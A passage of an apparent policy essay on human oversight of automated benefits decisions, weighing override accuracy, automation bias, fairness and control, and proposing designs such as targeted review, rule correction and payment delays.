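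An experiment on detecting lies, a task similar to spotting a dishonest claimant, illustrates the loss. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants who saw the predictions of a 90% accurate model were only 76% accurate themselves. Those who saw a weak model's predictions weren't significantly more accurate than that model.

The assumption of fixed skill needs some correction, because people behave differently when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes a "prevalence effect", in which people looking for something rare, such as diseased blood cells, say "no" more often and so miss more cases. Team A might likewise intervene less once it learned that most stops were right. If it reversed only 2% of right stops, it would reverse about 17% of wrong ones under the bell-curve model. With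 5% of stops wrong, it would fix about 7 errors, leave 33 people wrongly without their money, and add 15 new errors. That is a much smaller loss than before, and a gain if wrongful stops count five times as much as the added errors.

A better way to keep overrides useful is to restrict the grounds for them. Suppose caseworkers may reverse a stop only when a document shows that the software had a fact wrong, and they then reverse 30% of wrong stops and 1% of right ones. The break-even point falls to about 3% of stops being wrong, or below 1% if a wrongful stop counts five times as much as a wrongful reversal. Overrides restricted in this way can therefore remain useful even after the software has improved several times.

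### The control problem

People may also become worse at overseeing a system as it improves, because they tend to stop watching a machine that is nearly always right. Some philosophers and lawyers who study AI call this the *control problem*. Its causes include the fading attention and lost skills that Bainbridge described, but these scholars are mainly concerned about automation bias, which affects experts as much as beginners and which training does little to reduce.

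On this account, a caseworker stays alert when her software is often wrong. If it is right nineteen times out of twenty, she relaxes and misses the error. She also relaxes if it is almost never wrong, but that hardly matters because there are so few errors to miss. The most dangerous systems are therefore the fairly good ones, and adding a person to watch them doesn't make them safe.

An agency should therefore not normally let software take over all or part of a high-stakes decision unless the software is significantly better at it than a capable human expert. The main exception is for tools, such as statistical risk scores, that are plainly imperfect but use information people lack. An official may use these as long as she makes the decision herself.

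The same writers want agencies to divide the work so that people always have something real to do, and so that people and software don't interfere with each other's tasks. Where both are about equally good at a task, they could hand it back and forth to keep people in practice. An agency that must rely on monitors could plant errors to keep them alert. This also counters the prevalence effect, because the monitors encounter errors more often. Assigning a second monitor may not help much, because people who share a task tend to put less effort into it.

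A good example is New Zealand's public scheme that compensates anyone injured in an accident, whoever was at fault. It receives about 2 million claims a year and accepts around 96% of them. In 2018 the Accident Compensation Corporation, which runs the scheme, was planning to let software built from 12 million past claims accept the simple ones. The software would accept a claim for stitches after a cut, but send one for several severe injuries to a member of staff. Because it could not refuse claims, a mistake might lead the corporation to pay for something it shouldn't, but would not deny an injured person help.

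This design still looks good, and an agency could copy it by letting software pay claims but not stop them. The strict rule now looks weaker because AI outperforms people at many more tasks than it did in 2019. The rule would therefore allow far more software, including software that still makes errors people could catch. The better system in the break-even example may well beat any caseworker at spotting ineligible claims, but it also wrongly stops payments to 40 people, some of whom have a payslip that proves the mistake.

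The claim that people stay alert when a tool is unreliable is also doubtful for current systems. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were given 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them, yet participants who saw its suggestions adopted the wrong ones 61% of the time. When a model is good in general, people may trust it too much on precisely the cases an agency sends to them.

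According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), users also take fluent writing or citations as signs that an answer is accurate. Even experienced programmers who supervise AI coding agents assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. These signs don't reliably show where a system fails, so the distinction between obviously bad tools and tools good enough to be dangerous is less clear than it was for simple risk scores.

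The rule can also be too strict. Software that is only as accurate as caseworkers but decides in a day instead of six weeks may be better for nearly every claimant. Because of the control problem, an agency still can't justify mediocre software by pointing to the person watching it.

### Three rules for weighing

Suppose the council must choose between three systems. The errors in the table are those that remain after all review and correction. The gap is the difference between two groups in the share of eligible claims wrongly stopped. Control is the share of proven mistakes that staff can put right within a week. It stands for what the agency owes people it knows it has wronged.

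| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 10,000 claims | 100 | 180 | 300 |
| Gap between groups (percentage points) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Control | 20% | 70% | 95% |

Under a *weighted sum*, the council converts all three measures into errors and adds them up. If each tenth of a point in the gap counts as 10 errors, and each percentage point of control below 100% counts as one error, Alder scores 100 + 30 + 80 = 210, Birch 230 and Cedar 315, where lower is better.

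If the council sets a *minimum level* of control, it rejects any system below, say, 60% and compares the rest on errors and fairness alone. If it gives control *strict priority*, it chooses the system with the most control and uses the other measures only to break ties.

| Rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
| Minimum level of 60% | Birch | Cedar | Alder is excluded |
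| Strict priority for control | Cedar | Birch | Alder |

Strict priority is the hardest to defend. It ranks Cedar above a system with 94% control and half as many errors, which means accepting 150 more wrong decisions for one more percentage point of control. Someone who thinks control is a moral constraint doesn't have to accept this ranking, because a system either meets a constraint or breaches it, and control beyond the required level needn't count for anything.

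A weighted sum suits the view that control has final value, since a large enough gain elsewhere can then make up for losing it. But the result depends heavily on the weight given to control, which nobody knows how to measure. If each point of control is worth more than 1.4 errors, Birch overtakes Alder, and above 4.4 Cedar overtakes Birch. Choosing weights is a problem even within fairness. *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness* (2021) asks whether a 3% gain on one fairness measure is better than a 5% gain on another, and recommends that organisations use several indicators chosen for the context. If a council published its three figures separately, voters could at least see what it had traded off.

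The weighted sum also allows high accuracy to outweigh any claim to a correction. At Alder's agency, four out of five people who prove that it has made a mistake get no remedy that week, and as in Catherine Taylor's case, a low overall error rate does not justify leaving them without one.

For this reason I think the best of the three rules is to require a minimum level of control and, above that minimum, weigh control against accuracy and fairness in the ordinary way. The obvious drawback is that a system with 59% control fails while one with 61% passes. The council can soften this by allowing a system a few months to improve if it fails narrowly. In principle, an agency should correct every proven mistake, but checking documents takes time, so a practical standard has to allow for delay.

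An emergency should also justify less human control than the minimum. After a flood, an agency might pay thousands of people through software that nobody has time to supervise, because they would otherwise wait weeks. It should check their cases properly once the emergency is over.

### Where to set the minimum

The amount and kind of human control should depend on the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests layers of control, in which people approve a system as a whole, monitor it while it runs, and decide individual cases above a set value or when the person affected is vulnerable. The Canadian directive similarly calls for more human involvement when a decision's effects are harder to reverse.

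Higher stakes make mistaken overrides worse, even though they also seem to call for more control. In child protection, wrongly dropping a case may leave a child in danger, and wrongly opening one can tear a family apart. The break-even point moves in favour of overrides only when the errors people fix are worse than those they cause. This is often true for rent money, so it makes sense to require human involvement before stopping a payment but not before making one.

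Whether a harm can be reversed affects when human control is needed more than how much is needed. If back pay would fully repair the harm from wrongly stopping a benefit, it is enough that someone can reverse the decision quickly. But if the claimant will lose her home on Friday, someone must be able to reverse it before then. A reasonable minimum would be that claimants can reach someone with the power to reverse a decision before it causes any harm that money can't undo.

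Automated systems can act too fast for a person to intervene. In high-frequency trading, a system may make many more trades while a person is diagnosing a fault. The minimum control then has to be limits that people set in advance and an automatic halt when the system exceeds them. Benefits agencies can rarely justify a lack of human intervention this way, because they seldom need to stop a payment within seconds.

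A high volume of decisions makes it harder for people to review each case, but they can still control the rules. An agency that stops 80,000 claims a month would need 40,000 hours to check each one carefully for half an hour. If a fault affects 1% of stops, however, a random sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected case, whether the agency stops 80,000 claims or 8,000. The reviewer still has to recognise the fault when she sees it. Because one bad rule does more damage in a large system, high volume is a reason to demand more power to correct rules, even where checking every stop is unrealistic.

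### What the formulas leave out

The break-even calculation shows a conflict between accuracy and control, but a council shouldn't base its policy on the table alone. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, makes this argument about two better-known conflicts, between accuracy and fairness and between accuracy and interpretability (how well people can understand a model). Fazelpour thinks many writers are wrong, for several reasons, to treat a formal trade-off between two properties of a model as proof that society must choose between two values.

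If designers restrict themselves to models that meet some condition, the best model left can't be more accurate than the best one overall. But it may be just as accurate, because many different models often predict about equally well, and some of them may meet the condition. Likewise, requiring human controls such as a release button and a list of stopped claims restricts the designer but needn't make the software's predictions any worse.

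When accuracy and fairness do appear to conflict, the figures may measure the wrong thing. Fazelpour cites health software that used spending on a patient as a stand-in for medical need. Spending was an especially unreliable guide to need for Black patients, so a model could predict spending accurately and still treat them unfairly. Predicting need itself could have improved both fairness and the accuracy that doctors cared about.

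The table has a similar weakness. It lists 152 of Team A's reversals as mistakes, perhaps because the claimants had broken a rule. But some may have missed a deadline while looking after a dying parent. If 64 of the 152 reversals were justified for reasons like this, the team corrected as many injustices as it caused errors, 88 of each.

Fazelpour also argues against comparing models on accuracy alone when officials use them as aids, because a less accurate model can lead to better decisions if people understand it well enough to know when it fails. Suppose a simpler program wrongly stops 80 of 800 claims, compared with 40 for the more accurate program, but shows the income figure it used and its source document. If caseworkers then reverse 64 of the wrong stops and 14 of the right ones, 30 errors remain. The more accurate program leaves 40 errors if nobody reverses its stops, and 168 if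 Team A reviews them in its old way.

The relations between control, accuracy and fairness also change over time. An update can make a model more accurate overall but introduce errors in cases where its users had learned to rely on it.

Fazelpour doesn't claim that hard choices disappear. For example, letting more people take part in decisions and contest them can cause delays or even make the decisions worse. The argument also shouldn't be used to excuse bad software. If an agency says its less accurate program works better in the hands of its staff, it should have measurements of how well the staff and the program perform together to support that claim.

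### Designs that ease the conflict

An agency can make better use of its overseers by sending them only the cases where they are likely to help. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated this for SNAP, the main American food benefit. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to pay part of the programme's cost. Many states therefore want experienced staff to check decisions before payment, but they can't check every one.

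Reviewers can use a statistical risk score to find the cases most likely to contain an error, but the score doesn't show where in a case to look. A language model could compare the documents with what the caseworker entered and flag a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip, but it would miss a job the applicant never mentioned. In the simulation, reviewers who used both tools brought 26 of 27 jurisdictions below the threshold, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for flags alone. In the typical jurisdiction where both the combination and risk scores alone succeeded, review with risk scores alone cost about seven times as much.

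These savings depend on assumptions that nobody has tested in practice. Chohlas-Wood assumes that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and fixes a real error 80% of the time, while an ordinary check of one part of a case takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time. Combined review remained cheaper in most places when these figures varied. But the simulated reviewers never turn a correct payment into a wrong one, which is the mistake that made Team A harmful. The simulation also leaves out delays and wrongful refusals, so a state could meet the 6% target and still fail many eligible families.

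Reviewers' accuracy depends on what they are shown as well as which cases they get. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual statements that an AI was unsure about. Showing them the evidence the AI had found, but not its verdict, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and made no significant difference where it was wrong. Help that included the verdict encouraged people to rely on it too much. A benefits agency could likewise show caseworkers the payslip and the figure the software took from it, but not the fraud score.

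Agencies can also move staff from reviewing individual cases to correcting the system's rules. If 30 of the 40 wrong stops come from reading monthly pay as weekly, one correction prevents all 30 next month without reversing any correct stops, and nobody has to stay alert through 760 correct decisions. Staff should first run the new rule on past claims and check every decision that changes, so that they catch a mistaken correction before it affects new claims. The people affected by the other ten wrong stops would still need someone who can override those decisions.

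A third design delays the harmful effect. Crootof and colleagues include slowing automated decisions down, which they call friction, among the roles people can play, but a waiting period can also do this without anyone watching. Suppose the agency keeps paying £20 a day for ten days after the software stops a claim, so the claimant has time to send in proof. If half of the 800 stops are wrong, the agency pays £80,000 to ineligible people, or £200 for each of the 400 people protected. If only 40 stops are wrong, it pays them £152,000, or £3,800 for each person protected. Like overrides, delay becomes more expensive per person protected as the software improves, though £3,800 may still be less than the cost of an eviction.

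The agency could reduce the cost by continuing payments only for claimants who reply promptly. If 100 people replied, including 30 of the 40 whose claims it had wrongly stopped, the cost would fall to £14,000, or about £470 for each of those 30 people protected. The other ten would lose their money at once, and they may well be those who find letters and deadlines hardest to manage.
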